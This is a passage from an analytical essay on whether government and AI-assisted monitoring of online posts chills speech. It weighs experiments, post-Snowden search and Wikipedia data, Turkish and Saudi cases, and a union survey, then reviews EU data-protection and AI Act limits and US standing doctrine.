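It is less clear why comfort fell. The articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. If this feeling alone explained the result, each extra point of it would have to cut comfort by more than four points, which is more than the scale allows. Either the survey measured the feeling badly or the articles also affected comfort in some other way. For example, a story about frightened women may make abortion seem a more dangerous subject, regardless of who is collecting data.

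Learning about data collection doesn't always make people more cautious. Festic and colleagues describe an experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) with 500 mostly female Austrian students. Teaching them facts about data collection or ways to protect their privacy had no significant effect on their behaviour. The students who learned facts experienced less chilling over time. A lesson may leave people feeling more in control than an alarming news story does. Students may differ from other people in this respect.

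### Stated comfort and actual posts

Some of the experiments recorded only what people said they would do or how they felt, while others required a small action. Someone might tell a researcher that they feel uneasy about criticising the police and then do it anyway.

| Experiment | Outcome | Required an action? |
|---|---|---|
| Stoycheff's Facebook experiment | Likelihood of responding to a made-up post | No |
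| Xu | Willingness to express views or protest | No |
| Festic and colleagues, opinions | Comfort with sharing an opinion | No |
| Festic and colleagues, searches | Searching for sensitive information and pasting in a link | Yes |
| Festic and colleagues, disclosure | Answering a personal question or declining | Yes |
| Karpa | Answering a political question or declining | Yes |

In Switzerland, what participants did changed as well as their ratings. Articles about data collection lowered the odds that a person would search and paste in a link by 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question by 23%. For someone with a 50% chance of doing each, the first would fall to about 46.5% and the second to about 43.5%.

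But answering a researcher is very different from posting in public. A post reaches neighbours and employers as well as the police, so people may be more cautious about posting than about answering a survey. On the other hand, they may stay silent more readily in a survey, where they only have to click "prefer not to answer", whereas Dan has to give up the satisfaction of complaining. Counting refusals also misses the change Penney expects, in which Dan still posts but more politely. Nor do Karpa's figures include anyone who gave a safe but false answer.

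### Experiments on AI monitoring

None of these experiments told people that AI was monitoring their public posts and sending some to the police. A few other experiments come closer in some respects.

In a later experiment with 540 Americans, Stoycheff showed participants a website privacy policy that mentioned either tracking cookies or content moderation. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the mention of cookies made people less willing to express political views. Adding a national security justification eased some of the fear but did not reduce this effect. People may therefore mind being tracked more than having a post removed, and a system that forwards posts with their authors' details is mainly a form of tracking.

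Cookies usually serve companies, however, and people may respond differently to the police. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) found that corporate and government surveillance have partly different chilling effects, which is another reason for caution about applying the Swiss results to police monitoring.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that told some writers that an AI detector would check their text. The experiment concerned AI-assisted writing rather than political speech, and the writers faced no real penalty. *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes an experiment on a hypothetical government system that would use facial recognition and other data to identify offenders. Some respondents read that it could find people who had joined an unauthorised protest. The researchers asked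 whether people supported the system, which does not show whether they would censor themselves, since someone can oppose a system openly or support it and still keep quiet.

AI could make a chilling effect either weaker or stronger. Xu argues that machines feel less intrusive than people because nobody seems to be present. But Dan could once assume that no officer had time to read his posts, and AI makes it believable that something reads them all. A city could test this on its own complaints forum by telling randomly chosen users, truthfully, that an officer, a program or both would read their posts. Researchers could then compare what each group posted, including its tone. They would have to check whether users discussed the messages with each other, because the groups would then no longer be separate.

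### What a reminder leaves out

These experiments measure the effect of reminding people about surveillance, not the effect of surveillance itself. Karpa's comparison group received no reminder, but its members lived under the same government as the other participants and may have learned caution years earlier. About 31% of them declined to answer the political questions, compared with 22% for the question about working hours. Some of that nine-point gap may come from long-standing fear, and some from people who have no opinion on sanctions. If surveillance has already silenced most of the people it can silence, a reminder will have little further effect. Karpa calls the effect he found modest compared with earlier estimates of self-censorship in China.

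The experiments also miss anyone too frightened to answer a political survey. Those who do take part may feel safer than usual. In Switzerland, Festic and colleagues later held discussions with 33 participants, some of whom said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university running it.

For both reasons, experiments could understate self-censorship, but they could also overstate the effect of any one reminder. A survey shows people the warning moments before they decide whether to speak, which rarely happens when they post in ordinary life. Research on persuasion suggests that this difference can matter. Chatbots told to change people's minds can be very persuasive, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence comes from surveys that pay people to have such a conversation.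 In that study, some people instead used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, and only when the subject came up. Eight weeks of this had little effect on their views. Fear may work differently from persuasion, especially if the police have just visited a neighbour. Still, Karpa's three points are not a sound basis for estimating how many posts go unwritten.

Participants might also guess what the researchers want and behave accordingly, but this seems a smaller problem. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a test with more than 12,000 people in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results. Festic and colleagues told their participants that the study was about online news, and those who joined the later discussions had not guessed its real purpose.

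### When a small effect falls on a few people

Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026) acknowledge in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* that effects in this field tend to be small. A small average effect could still do serious harm if it came from a large effect on people whom others rely on for information.

In Karpa's study, the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by only 0.9 points among everyone else. Foreign media consumers were about a third of the sample but accounted for roughly three-quarters of the extra refusals. Karpa thinks this group recognises dangerous subjects more readily. If they stop talking, people who see only domestic news may lose their best chance of hearing anything else.

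This finding is less secure than the average effect. The reported interval for the difference between the two groups is about 1.6 to 9.0 points, which is probably too narrow for the same reason as before. Foreign media also includes Russian channels, and only about a third of the Russian channels people named were openly in opposition, so following them doesn't necessarily make someone well informed. People with higher education did not react significantly more than others. Karpa also accepts that people who saw only domestic media may already have been so cautious that the reminder could hardly affect them.

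Even with the reminder, foreign media consumers were less likely to decline a question than otherwise similar people. The gap was about 14 points without the reminder and about nine points with it. Karpa's figures therefore contradict the last line of *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, "The people who know the most say the least".

The pattern also casts doubt on Xu's argument that anything that deters students should deter the general population even more, because students are unusually ready to protest. In Kazakhstan, the people who were most willing to speak reacted most. They had more speech to cut back, and the same could be true of students.

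There is even less evidence about the people most exposed to punishment. In Switzerland, women, older people and people with less education were already less comfortable sharing opinions, but Festic and colleagues found no consistent sign that articles about data collection affected them more. None of these experiments separately measured the effect on people such as foreign students who could lose a visa over a post.

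How much it matters that a few people stay silent depends partly on whether others can report the same thing. If 1,000 people know about long waits at a police station and 30 stop complaining, the police will still hear about the problem. If only three people saw an officer hit someone and the one who filmed it keeps quiet, the public may never find out. An average over the whole population doesn't distinguish between these losses. Researchers could do so by recruiting people with something specific to report, such as tenants with unsafe housing or witnesses to arrests, and recording whether they report it.

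## Changes in online behaviour and what people report about their own silence

Records of Wikipedia visits show what people did when they weren't trying to please a researcher. People who looked up "dirty bomb" in 2013 had no idea that anyone would study their visit, whereas participants in an experiment on self-censorship know that a researcher will read their answers. But researchers who use such records can't choose who hears about surveillance. They have to find a moment when almost everyone heard about it at once, compare behaviour before and after, and work out what else changed at the same time.

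The moment researchers have studied most is June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Snowden's documents about the NSA. The surveillance was already years old, and only public knowledge of it changed. Schauer and Penney would both expect people to react to that change.

### Wikipedia traffic after June 2013

Penney took a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media and found 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched its "terrorism" category, on subjects such as suicide attacks and nuclear enrichment. He used the list as a source of subjects that a nervous person might avoid, and didn't assume that readers knew about it. He counted monthly views of the articles from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all.

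Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards. Penney calls this a drop of 19.5%, though the two averages give 19.0%. An average can mislead if views were already rising or falling, so he also fitted a line with a break in it:

views = *a* + *b* × (month number) + *c* × (1 after the revelations, 0 before) + *d* × (months since the revelations)

Here *b* is the trend before June 2013, *c* is the sudden change in views and *d* is the change in trend. With all 48 articles included, *c* was a loss of about 995,000 views, over 30% of the total for May, and the trend didn't reliably change.

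One article had a large influence on this result. Many people read the page on Hamas during its wars with Israel in November 2012 and July 2014. In July 2014 it had 1.2 million views, about 17 times its usual number. Without that page, the sudden drop was just under 25%, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month turned into a fall of about 26,000. Penney's evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on leaving out the Hamas page, which he had good reason to do because war drove its numbers. But the page's views also show that many people were still willing to read about a banned terrorist group a year after the revelations, when they badly wanted information.

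Total Wikipedia views also fell about 15% in June 2013, which Penney accepts could account for more than half of the drop for terrorism-related articles. To test whether the rest was specific to that topic, he compared the 30 articles that seemed most privacy-sensitive with articles on related but harmless subjects.

| Articles | Sudden change in views | After a statistical correction | Statistically significant? |
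|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive | −26% | −25% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | −19% | −7% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | −2% | – | No |

The correction accounts for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the previous month's. The comparison supports Penney, but less decisively than he suggests, because a 19% drop that might be due to chance could also be real.

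Two other explanations seem harder to dismiss. First, the formula has no term for the time of year, and students probably look up fewer things in June. The months before the revelations include one summer, while the shorter period afterwards includes two. Second, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent people to articles about terrorism, in which case views would have fallen back by June anyway. Articles about bridges would show no such pattern, so the comparison groups can't rule this out.

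Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. This was higher than the scores for his other questions, and he takes it as a sign of avoidance, but it is still on the "unlikely" side of the midpoint.

A modest drop in June 2013, perhaps around 10%, is a reasonable reading of all this. The lasting decline is much less certain.

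### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker had already studied the same event in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), which compares Google searches in eleven countries before and after the revelations. According to Vice, nearly 6,000 people rated search terms for the study by whether using them might cause trouble with the US government or embarrass the searcher in front of family and friends. US searches for terms that raters thought might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%, Tucker says in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

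Google reports each term's share of all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100, so the figure for "anthrax" can fall because people search more for other things. Marthews and Tucker partly dealt with this by looking at less sensitive words, whose share seemed to rise while that of the most suspicious words fell. They couldn't tell whether some people had switched to another search engine, which would be a form of caution but wouldn't mean that anyone had stopped looking things up.

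One popular summary overstated the result, claiming that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this "a wild exaggeration" but accepted that there was a small but definite change. Marthews, who runs a digital rights group, had predicted an effect. Tucker, an economist at MIT, had not expected one, which makes it less likely that shared hopes shaped the result.

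In the other countries, searches also fell for terms that were only personally embarrassing, such as "eating disorder". Nobody risks prosecution for looking up an eating disorder, so Schauer's idea that citizens calculate their legal risk doesn't explain the drop well. A general discomfort at being watched seems a better explanation.

That discomfort may not have lasted. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% but were back to normal by the fifth week. Use of Tor, a network that hides people's browsing, rose by up to 10% for about three weeks. The share of users searching Bing for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points in a single day when Prince George was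 born that July. Newspapers kept covering surveillance throughout the period.

Preibusch measured interest in privacy and efforts to protect it, not avoidance of risky subjects. Someone could lose interest in the NSA and still feel uneasy about reading on dirty bombs. But if most people had stopped thinking about surveillance by August 2013, it is hard to see why fear of it would have kept reducing views of Penney's articles for another year.

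### Turkey's social media law

In *Legal Threats and Online Dissent*, Magesan, Morales and Muço (2026) studied posting, which is less private than reading an article. In 2020, Turkey passed a law requiring social media companies to open local offices and give the government users' data on request. The researchers collected 7 million posts by more than 700 Twitter users and compared dissenters, who had publicly criticised the law when the government announced it, with people the law was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities.

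The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose dissenters go from 100 tweets a month to 78, while celebrities go from 100 to 95. Whatever reduced the celebrities' tweets by five, perhaps a holiday, presumably reduced the dissenters' by about five as well. The remaining drop of 17 tweets is the estimated effect of the law. By this method, dissenters and political exiles posted 15 to 20% fewer tweets after the law took effect, and other users' engagement with their posts fell sharply. The effect disappeared in the long run.

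The way the researchers chose the dissenters may have skewed the results. People who criticised the law when it was announced may have been unusually active on Twitter that month, and would have posted less later whatever the government did. If so, their posting should have started to fall soon after the announcement, rather than when the law came into force, and there would be little reason for it to recover.

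The companies at first cooperated little with the government. In November 2020, it fined Facebook, Twitter and others 10 million lira, according to the Turkish free-speech group İFÖD. Facebook complied in January, but Twitter, where the dissenters were posting, had still not appointed a local representative when First Draft's *Turkey's clampdown on Twitter could lead to more disinformation* was published. Magesan and colleagues conclude that people reacted to expected rather than actual enforcement.

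This applies to the new law, not to Turkey in general. According to a police report cited in İFÖD's *Social Media Accounts Subjected to Legal Action*, officers examined 61,897 accounts in 2020 and took action against the users of 30,091 of them. Those users included suspected drug dealers and illegal bookmakers as well as people accused of insulting officials. In a 2018 survey by Oxford's Reuters Institute, 65% of Turkish participants already worried that posting their political views could get them into trouble with the authorities, the highest share in 37 countries, according to PEN Norway's *Turkey Indictment Project* (2021). People still criticising the government in 2020 were probably bolder than most. More timid people may therefore have reacted more strongly to the law, or may have had nothing left to delete.

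### Why the fading matters

In the model by Daymude and colleagues, an authority can silence everyone with a threat it never has to carry out, as long as people believe the threat. The Turkish results suggest that people stop believing it. They waited to see what would happen and, when little did, went back to posting.

If monitoring works the same way, its effect on speech depends heavily on what the authority does after reading the posts. If a city announces that it will count complaints and then only makes repairs, residents may go quiet for a few months and then resume posting as before. If it sends officers to Dan's door, his neighbours have a new reason to worry each time they hear of such a visit. Keeping people silent would therefore require repeated public punishments, and a government that doesn't want to silence people should worry most about the few cases that make the news.

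Applying this to every system may be too hopeful, though. Turkish users could see that Twitter was resisting the government. An agency that buys posts from a vendor needs no help from the platform, so its critics would not get that reassurance. The fading can also mislead researchers, because a study done in the month after an announcement will find a larger effect than one done two years later.

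### When crackdowns provoke more dissent

Some crackdowns don't reduce criticism even at first. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) studied what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known people for what they had said online, using more than 300 million tweets and Google search data from 2010 to 2017. Imprisonment deterred the people who had been imprisoned, but their followers became more critical, including of the royal family, and other prominent critics carried on as before. The arrests also drew attention to the prisoners and their causes.

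The Saudi followers seem to have become angrier, which is a serious problem for any simple account of chilling. In the model of dissent, each person's wish to criticise is fixed, so punishment can frighten people but can't make them angrier. However, the government may have made its arrests when discontent was growing anyway, which would make the crackdown look more counterproductive than it was. People who choose to follow a famous dissident are also likely to be bolder than the average Saudi.

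Esberg and Siegel, in *How Exile Shapes Online Opposition*, examined over 5 million tweets by 357 Venezuelan activists and found that they criticised the regime more harshly after leaving the country. Turkish exiles, by contrast, tweeted less after the 2020 law. These findings are compatible because the Venezuelans had just escaped a threat, while the Turks were already abroad when a new one appeared, and some may have feared for relatives or followers at home. The Venezuelan finding also concerns what activists said rather than how often they tweeted, and a person can tweet less often but more harshly.

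Saudi Arabia jailed well-known people, but monitoring software mostly finds people like Dan, whose arrest would draw a reaction from a few dozen friends at most. A crackdown on unknown people may therefore provoke less backlash than one on celebrities, unless somebody publicises it, as Paigelynn Gonyea did when she posted a video of the agents who visited her.

### The union survey

Records of posts can't show why someone stopped posting, so researchers also ask people. The largest recent survey about monitoring by the US government comes from three unions that are suing over it: the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the United Auto Workers (UAW), which also represents many graduate students. Each surveyed its own members about the monitoring of noncitizens' social media, and UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the results.

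| | UAW | CWA | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | over 1,000 | 223 | 1,655 |
| Already knew about the monitoring | 770 | 126 | 1,008 |
| Changed their social media activity because of it | 471 (61%) | 41 (33%) | 332 (33%) |
| Noncitizens who did so | 217 of 257 | 4 of 9 | 43 of 54 |
| Held back from posting at least once | 384 | 33 | 274 |
| Deleted an account | 122 | 16 | 89 |

The percentages leave out respondents who hadn't heard of the monitoring. That is reasonable for studying how people react to it, but it makes the effect on the whole membership look larger than it is. Among all respondents, about 20% in the AFT, 18% in the CWA and less than 47% in the UAW changed their behaviour.

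The totals also depend on who replied. A third of the UAW members who knew about the monitoring were noncitizens, compared with about 5% in the AFT. Among the citizens in these groups, roughly 50% in the UAW and 30% in the AFT had changed what they did online. Many citizens said they were protecting someone else. In the UAW, 275 people had changed their behaviour online partly because they feared drawing attention to international students they knew.

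Some effects reached beyond social media. Eighty-two AFT respondents and dozens in the UAW said they had changed their union activity. People stayed away from rallies, used false names in meeting minutes or refused to serve as picket captains, and one gave up a leadership post. Across the three unions, 570 people had become less willing to appear in photographs or videos that might end up online, or had otherwise changed their minds about doing so. But some members, mostly citizens, became more active because the monitoring angered them.

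According to EFF, which represents the unions, one member decided not to report a wage theft claim. That decision may have cost the member money.

### How far to trust it

Roughly one member in a thousand answered the survey in each union. The UAW has nearly a million active and retired members, and the AFT has over 1.8 million. The complaint's description of the survey doesn't include how the unions invited people or how many ignored the invitation. Members who had deleted posts had more reason to respond than those who had changed nothing, so the shares among all members are probably lower than the survey found, though it's unknown by how much.

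The survey's wording may have skewed the answers in the same direction. It called the programme "Viewpoint-Driven Monitoring of Non-Citizens' Social Media" and listed criticism of the Trump administration first among the programme's targets. This description reflects the unions' view, and a neutral researcher would have used milder language. The unions also need to show that the monitoring has harmed them, so high numbers help their case. But they have some reason to be careful, because the government's lawyers can attack any errors.

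Even so, the survey is good evidence that the effect exists. At least 844 people, including 264 noncitizens, said they had changed what they did online. The true number could be near zero only if large numbers of them had misremembered or made this up. However, the survey does not reliably show what share of all noncitizens, or even of all union members, have done the same.

The complaint also includes accounts from individual members. A green card holder in the CWA deleted an X account that was useful for finding work and dropped Palestine from a course. A UAW member on a student visa cut their online activity by about three-quarters. Lawyers picked these cases, so they aren't typical, but they show how fear can affect teaching and careers as well as posts. Interviews by independent researchers can also show such effects, with less reason for suspicion. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance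 and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe and concluded that fear of surveillance can make it harder to organise a political opposition, as well as to speak. Such interviews are useful for finding forms of self-censorship that a questionnaire would miss, but they can't show how common any of them are.

### Surveys of the wider public

In an August 2025 survey of 813 people in the United States, 27% said they were afraid to post controversial thoughts online because the government might punish them (Calvert, 2025, *Fear of Speaking Out Online*). But when people explained why they were afraid to speak in general, they most often mentioned violence (42%) and tension with family and friends (37%), so when someone stops posting, family tension may be a bigger reason than fear of the police.

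In Britain, researchers recruited 548 people in 2025 through Facebook, X, LinkedIn and Reddit, and asked how willing they were to speak out online now that the Online Safety Act was in force. People who worried about punishment were somewhat less willing, but general willingness to take risks predicted the answers much better. The 32 people who called themselves non-political were among the quietest, but they may have had nothing to post rather than been afraid to post it. The survey has no earlier round to compare with, so it can't show whether the Act changed anything. People who answer a link on a political forum are also unlikely to be the ones who keep quiet the most.

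The writers' group PEN America surveyed more than 520 American writers in 2013, and one in six said they had avoided a topic for fear of surveillance (cited in Eddington, 2026, *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*).

### Why the three kinds of evidence disagree

Eddington argues that surveys and records of behaviour support each other because they "all point the same direction", and they mostly do. Experiments, search records and surveys all suggest that some people hold back when they think the state is watching, and since each method has different faults, they are unlikely to all be wrong. But Eddington leaves out Preibusch, who found little lasting change, and the Saudi study, in which followers became more outspoken. Stoycheff's experiment, which he does cite, found no detectable effect on average.

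The sizes are much further apart.

| Evidence | What changed | Size | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan | Refusals to answer political questions | up about 3 points | Measured within minutes |
| Google searches | Index for terms sensitive to the US government | down about 5% | Uncertain |
| Wikipedia | Views of terrorism articles, beyond the general fall | down about 10% | Disputed |
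| Turkish dissenters | Number of tweets | down 15–20% | Faded |
| Pew Research Center (2015) | Americans who said they had changed how they use search engines | 17% of those aware of the surveillance | Asked once |
| Union members | People who said they had changed their social media activity | 33–61% of those aware of the monitoring | Asked once |

Part of the gap arises because the surveys count people who changed anything at all, while the records measure how much activity changed. If 100 people each write 50 posts a year, and 40 of them each drop one post out of fear, a survey will find that 40% of people have censored themselves, while the number of posts falls by 0.8%.

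The same reasoning can reconcile Pew's 17% with Google's 5%. Pew's figure covers only adults who had heard of the surveillance, about 88% of the total, so some 15% of all adults had changed how they searched. If they had been searching for sensitive terms as often as everyone else, cutting those searches by a third would have produced a 5% drop. This doesn't prove that they did, as some may just have switched search engines, but the survey and the records don't contradict each other.

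The people and the threats also differ between studies. Karpa reminded people that the government might be able to get data about their online activity. Turkish dissenters faced a law aimed at users like them, and foreign students in the United States could lose their visas over a post. The reactions get larger in that order, as both Schauer and Penney would expect. Selection adds to the pattern, because frightened people had the most reason to answer the surveys with the highest figures.

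How long the changes last is harder to compare, because ten-minute experiments and one-time surveys can't measure it. Only the records of online behaviour cover a long enough period. The clearest case is Turkey, where online activity recovered after the threat led to little action.

Foreign students in the United States are repeatedly reminded that their posts can affect their visas. In October 2025, the State Department announced that it had revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, and three days later it called Bluesky "a great place to research visa revocations". Students also have to give their account names when they renew a visa, so they have to think about their old posts again every few years. If people stay afraid because they see enforcement, these students would probably stay quiet for much longer than the Turkish dissenters did.

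## Legal limits on purpose and their tests in court

Foreign students who stay quiet because officials might read their posts can ask an American court to stop the monitoring, but they must first show that it has harmed them. European law applies earlier, since a public body in the EU needs a stated purpose before it collects a post and a legal basis before it uses the post for anything else.

### A flood complaint that reaches the police

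The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a body collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". A post with an account name attached is personal data even if anyone can read it. The body may later use the data for another purpose if it is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends mainly on five factors: the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the body collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people concerned, and any safeguards.

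Suppose a town's drainage department uses a classifier to find public posts about flooded streets, and stores each post with its author's account name. The police then make two requests. In one, they are investigating who sabotaged a pump on 3 May and want that day's posts mentioning the pump. In the other, residents are planning a protest about the floods, and the police want the name of every account that has criticised the council's response in the past two years.

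| Factor | Sabotaged pump | Planned protest |
|---|---|---|
| Link to repairing drains | Fairly close, since both concern why the pump failed | Weak |
| Setting | People wanted the town to stop the flooding | The same, and the council would be handing over its own critics |
| Sensitivity | Low for most posts | High, since criticism can reveal political opinions |
| Consequences | A witness or suspect hears from the police | The police hold a list of critics |
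| Safeguards | One day and one pump | None |

The pump request might pass this test, and the protest request should fail it. But the police can often avoid the test, because the GDPR doesn't require it when a national law provides for the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue an aim such as preventing crime. If the country's criminal code obliges the town to answer police requests, the dispute is about whether that law is necessary and proportionate.

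Once the police have the posts, a separate EU law, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, applies. It lets them reuse data for another policing purpose, even an unrelated one, if the law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate. Officers could check the posts about the pump against a later case of sabotage, but not if a camera had already shown them the culprit, because they would no longer need the posts. To reuse posts for the protest, they would have to name a crime or a threat to public security, and a peaceful march is neither. Even if they could name a threat, using two years of complaints would usually be disproportionate to it.

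The EU's Court of Justice applied the directive's test in a Bulgarian case in 2022. Prosecutors had recorded a man's details as a possible victim of a crime and then used them to prosecute him. The court treated the prosecution as a new purpose that had to pass the test, even though both uses were police work. So the directive restricts the police, though much less than the compatibility test restricts the drainage department. Neither law covers national security work, which EU countries regulate themselves.

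### When the purpose is "public safety"

If the town had stated the classifier's purpose as "public safety" instead of "repairing drains", nearly all of this protection would disappear. Watching a protest is arguably a matter of public safety, so the police could say they were using the posts for the original purpose, and nobody would have to ask whether a new purpose was compatible with it.

The necessity test also gets weaker when the purpose is broad. Officers don't need two years of complaints to find out who broke a pump. But if their purpose is to keep the public safe in general, almost any fact about anyone might help, and it is never clear that they have enough.

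In a 2013 opinion, European data protection authorities advised that phrases such as "IT security" and "future research" are usually too vague to count as a purpose. "Public safety" seems at least as vague. However, the police directive lists protection against threats to public security among the purposes it covers, so a police force can quote the law's own words. A useful check is to ask what the stated purpose would rule out. Listing protesters would clearly fall outside "repairing drains", but it could fit within "public safety", which rules out almost nothing.

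### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by their use. It bans some uses and classes others as "high-risk", which places extra duties on the maker and the user.

| Use | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Sorting flood complaints for repair crews | Not on the high-risk list |
| Deciding which flood victims rescuers reach first | High-risk |
| Profiling people during a criminal investigation | High-risk |
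| Assessing the security risk of people who want to enter the country | High-risk |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone | Banned |
| Scraping photographs indiscriminately to build a facial recognition database | Banned |
| Listing people whose posts criticise the government | No specific ban |

The gap in the bottom row is surprising, because the Act does restrict software that infers emotions or political opinions. But those rules cover only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and not from text. Someone on a list of critics would have to rely on data protection law and the right to free expression instead. A police force's claim that its classifier labels posts and doesn't profile people would be hard to believe if the labels went into files on the people who wrote the posts.

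ICE's plan to search a person's earlier posts for a "proclivity for violence" would come close to violating Europe's ban on predicting crime from personality. It might still be lawful there, because the search starts from an actual threat and the ban covers only predictions based on a profile alone.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems include keeping logs, documenting how the system works, testing its accuracy and providing for human oversight. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before they first use such a system. For policing and the other uses in the table, the Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Police forces may therefore not have to meet them yet. Public bodies with older systems have until August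 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly.

### The American rule on records of speech

The closest American equivalent is a clause of the Privacy Act of 1974. It bars federal agencies from keeping a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, which include speech, religion and protest, unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person agrees to it, or it is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity".

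The law enforcement exception can undo the rule, much as "public safety" does in Europe. ICE could say that its file on Paigelynn Gonyea was part of an investigation of threats against officers, which is certainly a law enforcement activity. Gonyea could reply that a post hoping for an officer's indictment is not pertinent to that investigation.

Courts disagree about whether an agency may keep its records after an investigation ends. In 2004, the FBI wrote a threat assessment of the website Antiwar.com that did not lead to a full investigation. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), a federal appeals court in California ordered the bureau to delete the assessment, because the FBI has to justify keeping a record as well as making it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled in 1996 that an agency may keep a record that was pertinent when it was made. Under that rule, a mistaken suspicion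 could stay in a person's file for decades.

The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents. This excludes foreign students on visas, although they have the most to lose from a file on their opinions. This clause does not bind city police or private vendors either.

### Why fear alone is not enough

To sue in an American federal court, a person needs standing. This means they must have suffered a real injury, or face one soon, that the defendant caused and a court could put right.

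In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Vietnam War opponents who sued over army surveillance had not shown the injury needed to bring their case. The majority called the chill on their speech "subjective" and required them to show a specific harm or the threat of one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications. Some had flown abroad to speak to clients in person to avoid interception. The court, again split five to four, held that they could not prove anyone would intercept their calls, and that spending money to avoid a harm that might never come did not give them standing.

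Together, these rulings make secret monitoring very hard to challenge. Dan can't prove that Northgate police collected his post unless they tell him, and if he deletes it as a precaution, a court may say that he silenced himself. In June 2013, about three months after *Clapper*, Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its call records. In 2015, a New York appeals court let the American Civil Liberties Union challenge that programme because the group could now show that the government had its records.

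The two Supreme Court decisions have a reasonable basis. Without such a rule, anyone who disliked a government programme could sue by claiming to be afraid of it, and judges would end up supervising the whole administration. But experiments and search records suggest that self-censorship consists of small effects spread over many people who never meet an officer, and *Laird* keeps that kind of harm out of court.

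The Knight Institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio* describes a more recent court challenge. In December 2019, two American documentary film organisations sued over a rule that requires nearly all visa applicants to give the government every social media name they have used in the past five years. They said the rule stopped foreign filmmakers from speaking freely and deterred some from applying for visas. In June 2025, an appeals court held that the organisations lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the rule was constitutional.

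### Rulings on punishment for speech

Plaintiffs have had more success challenging the penalties than the monitoring. In September 2025, after a nine-day trial, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for university teachers who had challenged the arrest and deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics. He found that two cabinet secretaries had set out to chill speech.

The Stanford student newspaper and an anonymous foreign student brought a related case in California. The government first argued that they lacked standing, and lost. Both sides then agreed to a trial on written evidence and accepted the Massachusetts judge's findings of fact. In its *Memorandum of Decision* (2026), issued on 28 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that two powers in immigration law, one to deport people on foreign policy grounds and the other to revoke visas,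 are unconstitutional when the government uses them to punish protected speech.

The findings show how officials chose people. A Homeland Security team had to look into about 5,000 names, most of them from the Canary Mission website. It normally wrote a report on everyone it reviewed, but with so many names it concentrated on people involved in protests and wrote reports on fewer than 5%. Nobody had given the senior official in charge a definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". The State Department official who drafted recommendations on individual cases had no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and relied on what he called "a common understanding in our culture".

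None of the reports on the arrested students relied on violence or material support for terrorism. This is strong evidence that the students were selected for their opinions, though it is little evidence about AI. The ruling does not forbid the government to read students' posts, but it removes one reason to fear that monitoring, provided that officials obey the ruling and higher courts uphold it.

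In July 2026, a court in Washington also temporarily blocked a policy of denying visas to noncitizens, or deporting them, because of work such as fact-checking and research on technology companies. The Knight Institute (2026), which helped bring the case, says the court found that the policy probably discriminates by viewpoint.

### The government's case against the unions

In October 2025, three unions sued over the government's surveillance programme. One of their lawyers told The Intercept that earlier lawsuits had challenged visa revocations and that this was the first against the programme itself. The unions say that the government monitors noncitizens' posts, partly with AI, for opinions it dislikes, and threatens the people who hold them. They want the court to stop this and to order the government to delete the records.

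The U.S. government (2026) asked the judge to dismiss the case without a trial, for these reasons:

1. **Immigration law:** Congress sent legal disputes about deportation to immigration courts and then appeals courts. It also barred most other challenges to a decision to start deporting someone, and most orders that would stop officials from applying the deportation laws to a whole group.
2. **No single programme:** The unions have combined press reports, public statements and a handful of arrests. These involve several agencies, which use different tools on different groups of people.
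3. **Narrower monitoring:** Social media checks cover people who apply for visas or immigration benefits, not everyone who already has a visa or green card. A State Department cable from March 2025 told officials that they may not revoke a visa on suspicion alone.
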